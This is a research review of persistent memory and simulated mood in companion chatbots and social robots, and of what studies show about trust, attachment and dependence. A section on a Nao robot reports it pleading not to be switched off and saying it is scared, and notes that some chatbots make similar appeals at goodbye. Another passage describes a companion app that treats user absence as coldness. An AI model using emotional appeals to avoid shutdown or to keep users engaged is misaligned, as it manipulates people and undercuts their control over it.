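# Persistent memory and simulated mood in companion AI, and the attachments they create

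## How companion machines remember people and display feelings

Companion machines are robots and chatbots that people use for company as well as for tasks. A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, face or gesture. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can sustain a relationship with a user across many conversations. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI build chatbots for that role. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes users who instead make a companion out of a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by giving it a character and a record of past conversations. People became attached to chatbots as early as the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT released ELIZA, a program that did little more than mirror what users typed. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) recounts that his students'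 attachment to it startled him.

Unlike ELIZA, many current companions have persistent memory and simulated mood, and laws from 2025 and 2026 regulate both features. A system with persistent memory keeps information from one conversation and uses it in later ones. Simulated mood is a displayed emotional state that lasts beyond a single reply and affects the system's face, voice or words. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

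### From a conversation to a stored fact

A language model, the kind of AI system that writes a chatbot's replies, takes in text and produces more text. In most companions, conversations do not change the numbers inside the model that were set during training. Memory therefore sits mostly outside the model, as Cheong explains. Separate software stores information, later selects some of it and adds it to the text the model reads. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into extraction, updating, retrieval and answering.

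In an invented example of how the steps fit together, a user writes to her companion on Monday evening that her dog Biscuit won't eat, the vet suspects a kidney problem, and she is scared of losing him.

The software first extracts facts by sending the conversation to a language model with an instruction to list those worth keeping. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes one such instruction. The model must write every important fact, event and preference as a short statement that makes sense without the original conversation, and is warned that a missed fact is lost for good. From Monday's talk, the model might record "User's dog Biscuit is ill; the vet suspects kidney disease". It might also record "User is frightened of losing Biscuit", which is a fact about her rather than about the dog.

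Developers choose whether a system stores its own inferences about users, and users rarely see that choice. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects. GAIA, an assistant, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence, so that it does not come to treat its guesses as facts. Miru, a companion app, also stores the model's impressions of the user. It could record "User turns to me when she is afraid" even if she never confirmed this.

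*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 users donated. About 52% held psychological information such as fears or wishes, and 28% held personal data as European law defines it. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had written. ChatGPT saved 96% of all entries without a request from the user. The study identified requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save", so it missed those worded differently, though probably too few to change the 96% figure much.

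Extraction also misses many facts, so there is a fair chance that Biscuit is never stored. Chen and colleagues tested memory products from 2025 on long synthetic dialogues. On the shorter of their two test sets, the best product captured 74% of the facts it should have kept and the weakest captured 15%. No product's stored entries were more than 62% accurate on that set.

### Keeping the file current

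The software compares each new fact with similar old ones, then adds it, updates an existing entry or does nothing. Some systems also merge related facts periodically. The one in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) does so once fifty new facts have accumulated.

*ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered memory system for AI companions. The layers are a buffer of recent turns, summaries of whole sessions, a store of episodes and a consolidated profile of the user. A session summary becomes a lasting episode if its importance score reaches 0.5 or if the software recorded an emotional peak, so an emotional conversation can be kept even if its importance score is low.

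Then Biscuit dies, and on Thursday the user mentions only that she took his bed to the animal shelter. Her remark doesn't contradict the entry about a sick dog, but anyone who read both would understand that he had died. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and tests models on 400 scenarios built around it. The best general model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. On the simpler conflicts, it identified an outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but only 30% of the time when the question assumed the fact was still true, as in "What food should I buy for Biscuit?" Stronger models have come out since that test in spring 2026.

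Chao and colleagues traced a fault in LightMem, a memory product, that is not simply a matter of model strength. When new evidence arrived, the software had the matching old entry in view in about 60% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing a change. The entries about the sick dog and the donated bed would both stay in the file. Marking an entry as outdated does not always help either. According to *StaleBench* (2026), Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marks facts as invalid when it writes to its store but ignores the mark when it reads in its default mode.

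Companion systems also need rules for forgetting. Feng and colleagues found one component, Ombre Brain, that lets memories fade unless they are important, often recalled or emotionally intense. It archives faded memories instead of erasing them. Under that rule, the fear of Monday night would outlast most of what the user said that week, including things she might prefer the companion to keep. When a record is deleted, the assistant Leon only hides it at first, then removes it after a retention period.

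### Retrieval, insertion and the wrong moment

A user may build up hundreds of entries, and inserting all of them every time would be wasteful. The usual method converts each entry and each new message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The software then picks the nearest entries. ZifaMem adds two more terms:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

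Strength depends on an entry's age, its importance, how often the software has used it and its emotional tags. Suppose the user asks on Saturday what to cook for friends that evening. With invented but plausible values, the entry about her dog Biscuit has a similarity of 0.2, a strength of 0.9 and an importance of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.07 + 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.62. For an entry recording that she loves ramen, the same three values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 0.28 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.47. The software therefore ranks the dog above the ramen, even though the question is about dinner. Nearly two thirds of the weight goes to terms that don't depend on what the user has just asked, so an emotionally heavy memory can outrank a relevant one.

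In the last step before the reply, the software inserts the chosen memories into the text the model reads, along with the description of the companion's character, the recent turns and the new message. The model doesn't have to mention these memories, but models tend to use whatever they are given. In one setting in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant memory 86% of the time, while language models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, even when reminded to judge relevance first. More capable models did worse at this in multiple-choice tests. *PersistBench* (2026) recommends that developers match memories to the task rather than insert them all.

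Saturday's reply can now fail in two ways. If the software never retired the old fact, the reply might suggest a recipe and wrongly ask whether Biscuit is eating again. If the software did record the death, the reply might open by noting that this is her first weekend without him, which is accurate but interrupts an evening she had been looking forward to. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports the second kind of failure from interviews with people who use companions. One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?", two days after a low mood.

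As a remedy, Guo and colleagues instruct the model to check whether a memory is still valid, permitted, useful, timely and within scope. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, although the gain was not clear for GPT or Claude. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested the replies with users of companion AI.

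Many users write role-play fiction with their companions, which creates a further hazard because a summary can omit that a scene was invented. The companion could then treat a dog that fell ill in a story as a real one. When Fang and colleagues replaced the full transcript with ZifaMem's structured memory, Google's Gemini became ten percentage points worse at telling fiction from reality.

Still, the same work gives some reason to build such systems. Across four models, structured memory raised ratings of emotional intelligence from about 3.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with giving the model the entire raw history. But a much simpler method, which retrieves verbatim excerpts of old conversations, beat ZifaMem by 11 percentage points at following stated preferences. An AI judge gave all these scores, no human users took part, and several of the researchers work for the company behind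 ZifaMem. The results are evidence of how fitting the replies are, but evidence about bonds requires studies of people. Robots that remembered their users did build better rapport with them.

Unlike a chatbot with a login, a robot must also work out who is in front of it. If it confuses two customers, it applies one customer's history to the other. In *Coffee With a Hint of Data*, Irfan, Hellou and Belpaeme (2021) built test dialogues for a robot barista, including some with mistaken identities and wrongly recalled orders. None of the learning-based dialogue models of the time performed well enough for real use.

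### Mood as a stored number

The first way to simulate mood is to keep a number, let events push it up or down, and let it drift back towards neutral. Researchers often use several numbers, such as valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how energised it is). One is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *m* be valence, from −1 to +1:

new *m* = old *m* × 2^(−*t*/*H*) + *e*

Here *t* is the time since the last update, *H* is the half-life (the time the mood takes to lose half its strength) and *e* is the push from the latest event. The software limits the result to the allowed range. The decay term comes from *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which set the half-life at 120 minutes for characters in a simulated town. The added push replaces that paper's more elaborate appraisal of events.

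At eight on Monday evening the companion's mood is +0.2. The news about Biscuit lowers it by 0.8, to −0.6. The designer has set a half-life of two hours, so by ten o'clock the mood is −0.3. If the user then reports that the vet sounded hopeful, that raises it by 0.5, back to +0.2. Without that message the mood would reach −0.15 at midnight and about −0.01 by eight the next morning, and the companion would seem to have recovered by breakfast. If the designer had chosen a half-life of 24 hours, the mood would still be about −0.42 by then, and the companion would seem to have worried all night.

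To let a numerical mood affect replies, Fu and colleagues turn it into words. They match the number to the nearest points in a set of human emotion ratings, take the corresponding label, and add a description of the mood to the model's prompt. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auri, a messaging-app companion that works in much the same way. Auri tracks energy, valence and arousal. Invented activities such as studying lower its energy, a nightly rest restores it, and labels such as "tired" go into the prompt. A robot could also use the mood value to control its face or voice.

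Which events change a companion's mood matters more than the formula used to calculate it. The companion in *Deco* (2026) displays moods such as "Feeling Tired" on the phone's home screen, but its designers let it send unprompted messages only when its mood is positive or neutral, to keep it from becoming a nuisance. In Miru, by contrast, Feng and colleagues found that the mood variables shift as the user's absence grows, and that the prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. The arithmetic is equally simple in both, but Miru treats the user's absence as an event that affects the companion's mood.

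### Mood as an instruction

The second form sets the mood in words instead of a number. The operator (the company or person that makes the chatbot available) writes a persona instruction, for example that the companion is called Mika, is tender-hearted, and has been low since the user's dog fell ill. The software includes this text in the prompt for every reply. The model can write in a sad voice because it learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal by and about sad people. The sadness lasts as long as the instruction stays in the prompt, and if the operator changes "low" to "delighted", the next reply is cheerful.

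It is doubtful that a tracked mood improves replies. Fang and colleagues added a mood state to a companion that already had structured memory and found no measurable gain on any of five metrics. Without structured memory, the mood state helped Claude stay in character but lowered Gemini's emotional-intelligence score by about a third of a point out of five. A model that can read about a sick dog in its memory may not need a separate line telling it to sound worried.

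Qin and colleagues tested Auri on 96 people aged 18 to 26. In one comparison, 42 participants rated how their feelings changed after using it. The full version scored 3.67 on a five-point scale, and a version with only factual memory scored 3.24. The full version added both a simulated mood and a simulated daily life, so the gain cannot be attributed to the mood alone. In another part of the study, one group used Auri for a week with only the emotional component switched off. When the component returned, the group's average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.93, but the rating rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83, in a group that had the full system in both weeks. With only 15 and 12 people in the two groups, such a small difference is weak evidence that the mood improved the ratings.

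### Why a display is not evidence of feeling

Neither form shows that the machine feels anything, because the display would look the same with or without a feeling behind it. In the first form, "valence" is just the name a programmer chose for a variable, and renaming it "battery" would not change any of the calculations. In the second, the model writes sad sentences because it was instructed to, so they are evidence of the instruction rather than of sadness. Fu and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the model itself takes on the emotion.

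This does not prove that no AI system could feel. Cheong treats that question as unresolved, and argues that a user's belief in a responsive other can deepen attachment in the meantime. Users can know how a companion works and still have this impression. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had programmed hers to wake on a timer. Once, after waking, it looked up a school she had mentioned regretting, and she was moved. She said she had programmed him to wake, but what to do with the time was his decision.

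### What studies measure

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something that could let you down. The user trusts her companion if she follows its advice about the vet, or tells it things that would hurt her if they got out. Researchers ask people to rate a system's reliability and honesty, and observe whether they take its advice or tell it something private. Many chatbot studies borrow psychotherapy's working alliance questionnaire, which covers trust, bond and agreement on goals between a person and a helper. Ratings and behaviour don't always match, since people sometimes follow a machine they say they distrust.

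Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks the other's presence and is distressed by separation. The idea comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on children and their carers. Researchers who study attachment to machines usually adapt questionnaires about human partners, or show people pairs of circles with increasing overlap and ask which pair best depicts the relationship. These methods measure closeness, but distress at separation is harder to measure without an actual separation, which is one reason researchers learn so much from shutdowns.

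A person can be attached without being dependent. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for comfort in a way that is hard to cut back or that displaces other support. Opening the app first when frightened suggests attachment, while trying and failing to use it less, or no longer calling a sister, suggests dependence. Researchers assess dependence with questionnaires about craving, loss of control and neglected relationships, and some studies add usage logs. Hours of use are a poor measure of attachment or dependence, because a lonely person may talk to a chatbot a great deal without the chatbot having caused the loneliness. Finding out whether chatbot use causes loneliness requires a trial that randomly assigns people to different kinds or amounts of use.

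Grief is the response to losing someone or something that mattered, and it involves yearning, preoccupation, sadness and sometimes anger. Questionnaires for bereaved people measure its strength and duration, but they are an awkward fit for the loss of a machine. The American psychiatric manual allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder only after the death of a person. Researchers who study the loss of companion machines have mostly relied on interviews and on users' online posts, where the angriest and saddest users are likely to be over-represented. This material can show that grief occurs and what it is like, but it is weak evidence of how common it is.

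### The novelty effect

People are curious about a new machine, but their curiosity fades with repeated use. Because of this novelty effect, first impressions are a poor guide to later ones. Irfan and colleagues, drawing on earlier long-term robot studies, count personalisation among the things that can keep people engaged after the novelty wears off.

Single-session studies are weak evidence on attachment, partly because a high rating after an hour may mean only that the hour was fun. Longer acquaintance can also raise ratings, as it did in the Auri group whose system never changed. A deeper problem is that a participant in a single session has no chance to miss the machine, come back to it in trouble or try to give it up. Persistent memory also needs a second conversation to operate, unless the researchers stage a false history.

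Longer studies are also biased, because people who lose interest drop out and the averages cover only those who stayed. The better ones report who left and compare groups that used different versions for the same length of time. A single session is still good evidence on questions that don't depend on long-term use, such as whether people can tell a robot's face is meant to look sad.

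## Valerie and Laura: displayed mood, empathy and trust

Valerie was a receptionist robot and Laura was an animated exercise adviser on a computer screen. Both date from the early 2000s, well before chatbots ran on language models. They are still useful cases because people met them repeatedly, Valerie over nine months and Laura over thirty days. Researchers made Valerie's face show a mood. Laura had no lasting mood, but one version of her offered sympathy whenever a user reported feeling bad.

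### Valerie's changing face

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh installed a robot named Valerie in the entrance to one of its buildings, where it gave directions, looked up the weather and played a character. *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (Kirby, Broz and colleagues, 2005) reported on nine months of use. Many visitors kept coming back every day, but few exchanges lasted more than 30 seconds. Nine months is long enough for curiosity to fade, so the daily visits are some evidence of lasting interest. That evidence is weaker because anyone who worked in the building walked past the robot anyway.

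In *Interactions with a Moody Robot*, Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2006) varied the robot's face between happy, sad and neutral over a long experiment. The three faces were not very different. On days with many visitors, people spent longer with the robot on average when it looked happy or sad than when it looked neutral. On days with few visitors, the happy and sad faces went with shorter interactions than the neutral one.

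The happy and sad faces moved the average in the same direction, so people were probably responding to any expression rather than to happiness in particular. The reversal on quiet days is harder to explain, but busy and quiet days may have brought different people. A crowded lobby probably held guests with time to look at an odd machine, and an expressive face gave them something to look at. On a quiet day, most visitors may have been staff who wanted the forecast.

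The reversal could also arise because the average interaction length covers only the people who stopped, and the face may change who stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people stop at a neutral face and stay 40 seconds each. With an expressive face, those ten stay just as long, but ten others also stop and stay 20 seconds each. The average falls from 40 seconds to 30, although nobody leaves sooner and the total time people spend with the robot rises from 400 seconds to 600.

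### What the length of a visit measures

The length of visits to Tank, a later robot receptionist in the same building, depended heavily on the visitor. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk* (2010), analysed 1,180 interactions from the spring of 2008. People typed to Tank on a keyboard, and the average interaction lasted 55 seconds. About half of the visitors began with a greeting such as "hello", and they stayed 78 seconds on average, compared with 31 for the rest. The greeters were also more polite, told the robot more about themselves and paid more attention to its stories, which included a girlfriend, a dog and time at the CIA.

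Tank's software handled every visitor's first message in the same way, whether or not it was a greeting, so the robot did not cause that first difference. Lee and colleagues argue that the greeters already thought of the robot as a receptionist, while the others thought of it as an information kiosk. If the share of greeters varied from day to day, the average length would have varied too, regardless of the robot's facial expression.

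The length of a visit is a reasonable measure of whether a display holds someone's attention, but a poor measure of attachment. An employee who stops for twenty seconds every morning, and is disappointed when the booth is dark, may be more attached than a tourist who stays five minutes and never returns. A visit can also run long because the robot failed, for example when someone has to type the name of an office three times before getting directions. Repeat visits by the same person would be better evidence, but counting them requires identifying each visitor.

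The receptionist's design had the same problem. In *Affective Social Robots*, Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2010) built a fuller model of feeling for it, with separate parts for a quick emotional response, an overall mood and a long-term attitude towards each visitor. Unlike a mood, an attitude towards a particular visitor requires persistent memory and a way to recognise that person. Tank had a card reader that would have let it call people by name, but Lee and colleagues found that people rarely used it.

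### Laura's month as an exercise adviser

Laura's users did have to identify themselves, because each had a private daily conversation with her at home. Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), recruited 101 adults who wanted to be more active and randomly assigned them to three groups. All three groups recorded their exercise, wore pedometers and could read pages about walking. One group did only that. The second also talked for about ten minutes a day with a version of Laura that kept to business, and the third with a version designed to build a relationship. Laura spoke aloud from a script, and users answered by choosing phrases from a menu. Of the 101 participants, 89 finished the month-long study and 84 answered questions two weeks later.

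The relational Laura differed from the plain one in eight ways:

- She made small talk every day.
- She often talked about how the two of them were getting on.
- She addressed the user as a friend would, by first name.
- Her requests were phrased the way people phrase them to someone they know well.
- She responded with sympathy when a user felt bad.
- She often joked.
- She bridged the gap between sessions, for example by asking when they would next meet.
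- She used more gestures and gaze, and seemed to stand closer.

Bickmore and Picard measured the result with the working alliance questionnaire, which scores bond (liking and trust), agreement on tasks and agreement on goals separately. They adjusted some statements to suit a machine. For example, they added "at least in the best way she can" to the statement about mutual understanding so that people who knew Laura was software could answer honestly.

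| Measure | Plain Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (out of 7) | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond, day 27 (out of 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Whole working alliance, day 27 (out of 7) | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (out of 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, two weeks after the end | 2.04 | 2.62 |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | 35% | 69% |
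| Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity, end of the month | 6.25 | 6.22 |

Within the working alliance, only the bond scores differed significantly, and those differences were small and may be weaker than the paper reports. With about 30 people in each group, the printed means and standard deviations for bond on day 27 give a test statistic of roughly 1.2. The paper reports 2.26, and its one-sided test requires about 1.7 for significance. The same check does not overturn the results for liking, the wish to continue and the farewell. The finding on trust is therefore the least secure, because the study measured trust only as part of the bond score.

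At the end of the last session, the menu offered "Bye" and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you". After a month with the relational version, twice as many people chose the second as in the other group. Some may have chosen it out of politeness, since a bare "Bye" seems rude after a month of friendly talk. Other evidence is harder to explain that way. Two weeks after the conversations stopped, the relational group still wanted to work with Laura again more than the other group did. Three people, all from the relational group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

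People exercised no more with the friendlier Laura than with the other. All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards. Among the 45 or so participants who were least active to begin with, those who talked to either Laura reached thirty minutes of activity on an average of 5.7 days in the final week, against 3.4 days for those with no adviser. Bickmore and Picard picked out this subgroup after the study had begun, so the finding is tentative. It suggests that talking about exercise every day may help inactive people, but gives no sign that friendliness adds to the benefit. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not be enough without closer agreement on tasks and goals, and that the study was too small and short to detect a change in habits.

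Most of the users interviewed also found Laura's conversations repetitive at some point in the month, although the scripts varied from day to day, and a few felt that this hurt their motivation. One was eager at first because every response seemed new, but by the end could predict some of what Laura would say. Users disagreed about whether it mattered that she felt nothing. One didn't know whether Laura had feelings or cared, but said "it worked for me and I'm happy."

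### Eight changes at once

The comparison between the two Lauras shows that the eight behaviours together made people like her more, but not which of them did so. Sympathy might account for the whole effect, or the jokes might have annoyed people while the small talk more than made up for it. Bickmore and Picard accept that some of the behaviours may have been ineffective.

Some may also work only in combination. If a user has said that her knee hurts, a program can show sympathy immediately by saying "I'm sorry to hear that", but it needs memory to ask "How is your knee today?" in a later session. Laura's software could, for example, store the fact that a user liked to exercise with a friend and ask about that the next time they spoke. An adviser who expressed sympathy but had forgotten the knee by the next morning might seem less caring than one who never asked about it.

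The study tested two of the 256 possible combinations of Laura's eight behaviours, each of which could be on or off. To separate the effect of sympathy from that of memory, researchers would need four groups, one with both, one with neither and one with each by itself. Comparing the groups with and without sympathy would show what sympathy adds, and including a group with both would show whether the two reinforce each other. Bickmore and Picard calculated that their simpler design needed 30 people per group, and detecting this reinforcement would require more.

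An earlier experiment they describe did test one feature, small talk, on its own. Thirty-one people talked to REA, an on-screen estate agent that either made small talk or didn't. Small talk raised trust among extroverts and had no effect on introverts. If other features also work for only some people, an average across the whole group will understate their effect on those people. Researchers later used robots such as Snackbot to test memory separately from emotion.

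### Moods people catch from robots

Experiments on mood contagion, the tendency of one person's mood to spread to others, change only the emotional display. Xu's (2015) doctoral thesis from Delft, *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots*, distinguishes mood from emotion by how each is expressed. An emotion is short and intense and has its own expression, such as a start of surprise, while a mood is long and diffuse and shows only in how someone does ordinary things. A robot can therefore display a mood by changing how it waves or points, without any extra gesture. When people played an imitation game with a robot that moved in this way, they could tell its positive mood from its negative one, and their own mood and performance varied with it.

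*Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator* (de Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to group work. A small humanoid robot called Nao led 110 students in 29 groups through five tasks on student health in about 45 minutes. It said the same words to every group. For some groups it spoke in a bright voice, held its head up, made large, quick gestures and flashed coloured lights in its eyes. For others it spoke slowly in a low voice, hung its head and kept its eyes dark. A third set of groups had a neutral version.

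The students noticed the difference in the robots' moods, rating the cheerful robot's at 4.17 and the gloomy one's at 3.49 on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Their own mood barely differed, at 3.92 with the cheerful robot and 3.79 with both of the others. Average scores for cooperation and satisfaction were highest in the groups with the gloomy robot (4.53 and 4.51), a little above those with the cheerful one (4.43 and 4.41).

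de Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robot's mood improved the group's work. Their evidence is a chain of statistical links. Students who saw a cheerful robot rated it as more positive, students who rated it as more positive felt better themselves, and students who felt better gave higher scores for collaboration and satisfaction. Only the first link rests on random assignment. The others compare answers that the same person gave on the same questionnaire, and a student who arrived in a good mood might well rate the robot, the group and the session generously. The study is good evidence that people can read a robot's mood from its movements and voice, and weak evidence that the mood made the groups work better.

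### A robot that asks to stay on

A robot's words can affect behaviour more sharply, at least for a moment. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot. Each participant and the robot planned a week together and then answered questions about preferences, such as pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and stuck to the task with the rest. An experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies from a script. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged half of them not to and said it was scared.

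Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. People who switched it off despite the plea waited 10 seconds on average before first trying, about twice as long as those who heard no plea.

The ten minutes of friendly or businesslike talk beforehand made no significant difference to the decision, but they did affect how long people hesitated. People who heard the plea hesitated for 14 seconds after a businesslike session and 6 seconds after a friendly one, the opposite of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. The researchers think the emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot as a machine that only did its job. People liked the friendly robot better, and those who liked the robot more reported more stress afterwards.

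Some of the 13 people who refused did so out of compassion. One woman felt sorry for the robot because of its fear that it wouldn't wake up again. Others said they were surprised, were curious whether the robot would go on talking, worried about doing something wrong, or refused simply because they had a choice. The other 30 of the 43 turned it off anyway. The experiment provides little evidence about attachment, since nobody becomes attached to a robot in ten minutes, but it does show that a well-timed emotional appeal can change what people do even when they have no relationship with the robot. Some companion chatbots make similar appeals when users say goodbye.

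### Emotion as a signal at the right moment

The timing of that plea fits a broader argument by Fischer, Jung and colleagues. In *Emotion Expression in HRI* (human-robot interaction), they hold that people show emotion largely because a situation calls for it, and only partly because of what they feel. Bowlers, for example, tend to smile when they turn to face their friends rather than when they hit the pins. On this view, a robot should express feeling where convention demands it, as in a greeting or an apology, and shouldn't simply broadcast an inner state.

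Fischer and colleagues reviewed 27 conference papers from 2006 to 2017 on robots' emotional expressions. They found that 24, including the 2006 experiment with the receptionist's moods, treated an expression as having the same meaning in every situation. If they are right to object to this, the experiment's split result may have another explanation. A visitor in a crowd might take the receptionist's sad face as a joke, while a visitor alone in the lobby might take it as an unfriendly greeting.

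Fischer and colleagues support the argument with two studies of their own. In one, 36 people met two small robots, first John and then Jim, who greeted them in the same words. For half of the participants, John drew out his last syllables, as people do with friends, and Jim did not. For the other half, the reverse was true. The warmer greeting made no difference to how people rated John, but it made them more willing to talk to Jim again, raising that rating from 3.2 to 4.8 out of 7. Fischer and colleagues suggest that Jim could greet people more warmly because he seemed to have been there for the first introduction. But Jim sounded warm only when John had just sounded flat, so the contrast could explain the result just as well.

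In the second study, an online survey, 372 people picked a chocolate and then watched a video of a robot telling them it was unavailable, either plainly or with "Oh, I'm really sorry" and similar phrases. People found the apologetic robot friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging. Danish speakers, unlike speakers of the other languages, also found the apology more formal. Such differences between cultures would be surprising if a display simply revealed a state inside the robot. However, the survey had only 40 Danish speakers, and it tested polite wording as much as emotion.

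Xu argues instead for a display that lasts. A steady mood gives people a context for what a robot does next, which makes it more predictable and perhaps easier to trust. Both views can be right about different things. Someone who has just written that her dog is ill expects sympathy in the next sentence, whatever the companion's mood variable is. The studies behind Fischer and colleagues' argument lasted minutes, so they cannot show whether she would also want a lasting mood, with the companion still subdued at breakfast. A trial that ran for weeks and compared a lasting mood with well-timed sympathy alone would come much closer to showing this.

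### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent field studies have not yet filled that gap, and some test only a single signal. For *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), a robot handing out gift bags on a campus bumped into a table and then stayed silent, said "oops" or swore. Each visitor had one brief encounter with the robot.

*Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) compares older people's reactions to a robot and to a human stranger. Software that reads facial expressions detected a happy face at the start of the conversation in 21 cases with the robot and 22 with the human, and participants found the two about equally stressful. The paper takes the smiles as a sign that people accepted the robot as a partner in conversation. But the smiles may show only that participants were as polite to the robot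 as they would be to a person, since people smile when they greet strangers and, as with the bowlers, a smile can be a courtesy.

Other studies follow people for longer. In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025), 21 students had five sessions in university halls and departments with a robot that encouraged them to see upsetting situations differently. Their mood improved after each session, and over the five sessions they spoke at greater length and used more emotional language. This trend is encouraging because people usually disclose more to a listener they trust. But practice might also make people talk more freely, and talking a problem through five times might help with almost any patient listener, so the improvement can't be credited to the robot's emotional manner in particular.

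*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) studied people who used an emotional-support agent in daily life for two weeks. It compared the agent's estimates of users' feelings with their own ratings before and after each guided conversation, which catches changes that a questionnaire at the end would miss. Nineteen of the 24 participants remained at the end, and participants earned up to $80 depending on how many days they completed. Paying by the day helps get full diaries, but it makes continued use weak evidence of attachment. Laura's users received a flat $25 at the end, and the clearest signs of a bond in that study were what they said they wanted once the conversations had stopped.

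Long trials are also rare for a practical reason. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a new robot designed for such trials, points out that rapport and changes in behaviour emerge over weeks or months, while researchers depend on a handful of robots that are commercially fragile or exist only in the laboratory that built them. It cites Nao, the robot used in the group-work and switch-off experiments, as one example of a commercially fragile product. Faults often require someone to visit in person, and changing what a robot can sense or express may require rebuilding part of it. A 45-minute laboratory session avoids most of these problems.

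## Snackbot and other robots that remembered their users

Laura's references to past sessions were one of eight behaviours that Bickmore and Picard switched on together, so their study could not isolate the effect of memory. Later experiments came closer by comparing robots that looked and sounded alike but used a person's history differently. One of the longest involved Snackbot, a wheeled robot about four and a half feet tall that carried snacks to offices at Carnegie Mellon University in 2011. Its research team included the three people who had studied visits to Tank.

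### A robot that kept count

*Personalization in HRI* (Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2012) reports a four-month field experiment in which each participant received about two months of service. Thirty-two people signed up and 21 took part to the end. They ordered a free snack, such as an apple or a cookie, on a website, and Snackbot brought it to the office door on Monday, Wednesday or Friday afternoon. A typical exchange at the door lasted just over a minute. The robot drove itself, while a hidden operator chose its lines from a script.

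For roughly the first four visits, everyone heard the same kind of small talk, about the weather or the local baseball team. After that, nine participants also heard remarks based on their own history with the robot, while the other twelve still heard only small talk. Snackbot might point out that someone had now ordered the same snack five times and ask whether it was a favourite. It told people who had been out how many deliveries they had missed, and added that it was "glad to finally see you again". It also kept count of the times it had broken down in front of each person and apologised for them.

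Snackbot's memory was a log of orders, absences and faults, more like a shop's loyalty card than the stored facts about Biscuit. The robot did not use anything people said to it, because Lee and colleagues judged the speech technology of the time too weak.

Even so, people behaved differently towards the robot that used the log. In the later visits, people who heard personalised remarks volunteered something about themselves 0.68 times per visit, up from 0.26 in the early visits. The other group's rate in the later visits was 0.25. Those who heard personalised remarks also flattered the robot or gave it presents more often, 0.22 times per visit compared with 0.03. One woman put a battery on its tray in case it ran out of power.

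Lee and colleagues tested cooperation by having Snackbot make three requests near the end of each person's trial. It asked for ideas for a tour of the building, invited people to join it in a neck stretch, and offered a mystery snack instead of the one they had ordered. The personalised group scored 0.49 on a combined measure and the other group scored −0.45, with an overall average of about zero. When asked about the tour, one participant in the second group told Snackbot not to be ridiculous and asked for the snack.

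The measures of engagement were posture and laughter. Among people who heard only small talk, the share who stood upright to talk to the robot fell from 66% to 39% over the weeks, and more of them leaned on the door frame. The personalised group's posture did not change. That group also laughed more than it had at first, but the difference in laughter between the two groups was small enough that it could be due to chance.

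The effect of personalised remarks was clearer in people's behaviour than in their questionnaire answers. People who heard the remarks rated their closeness to the robot at 4.72 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for the others, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Satisfaction with the service was almost the same in both groups (6.05 and 6.22), and so was the wish to continue it.

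The behavioural results also call for caution. Because neighbours could overhear the robot, the researchers randomly assigned whole hallways rather than individuals, and they had only ten. If one hallway happened to be full of cheerful people, the analysis of cooperation would count each person as separate evidence. Snackbot also spoke one or two more times per visit when it made personalised remarks, which may have drawn more talk out of people. The paper leaves out some behaviours that did not differ between the groups, such as gaze and nodding, so the published results look more uniform than the full set. However, the participants who got only small talk had described themselves at the start as more interested in friendly service, so a difference in sociability can't easily explain why they warmed to the robot less.

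### Being noticed

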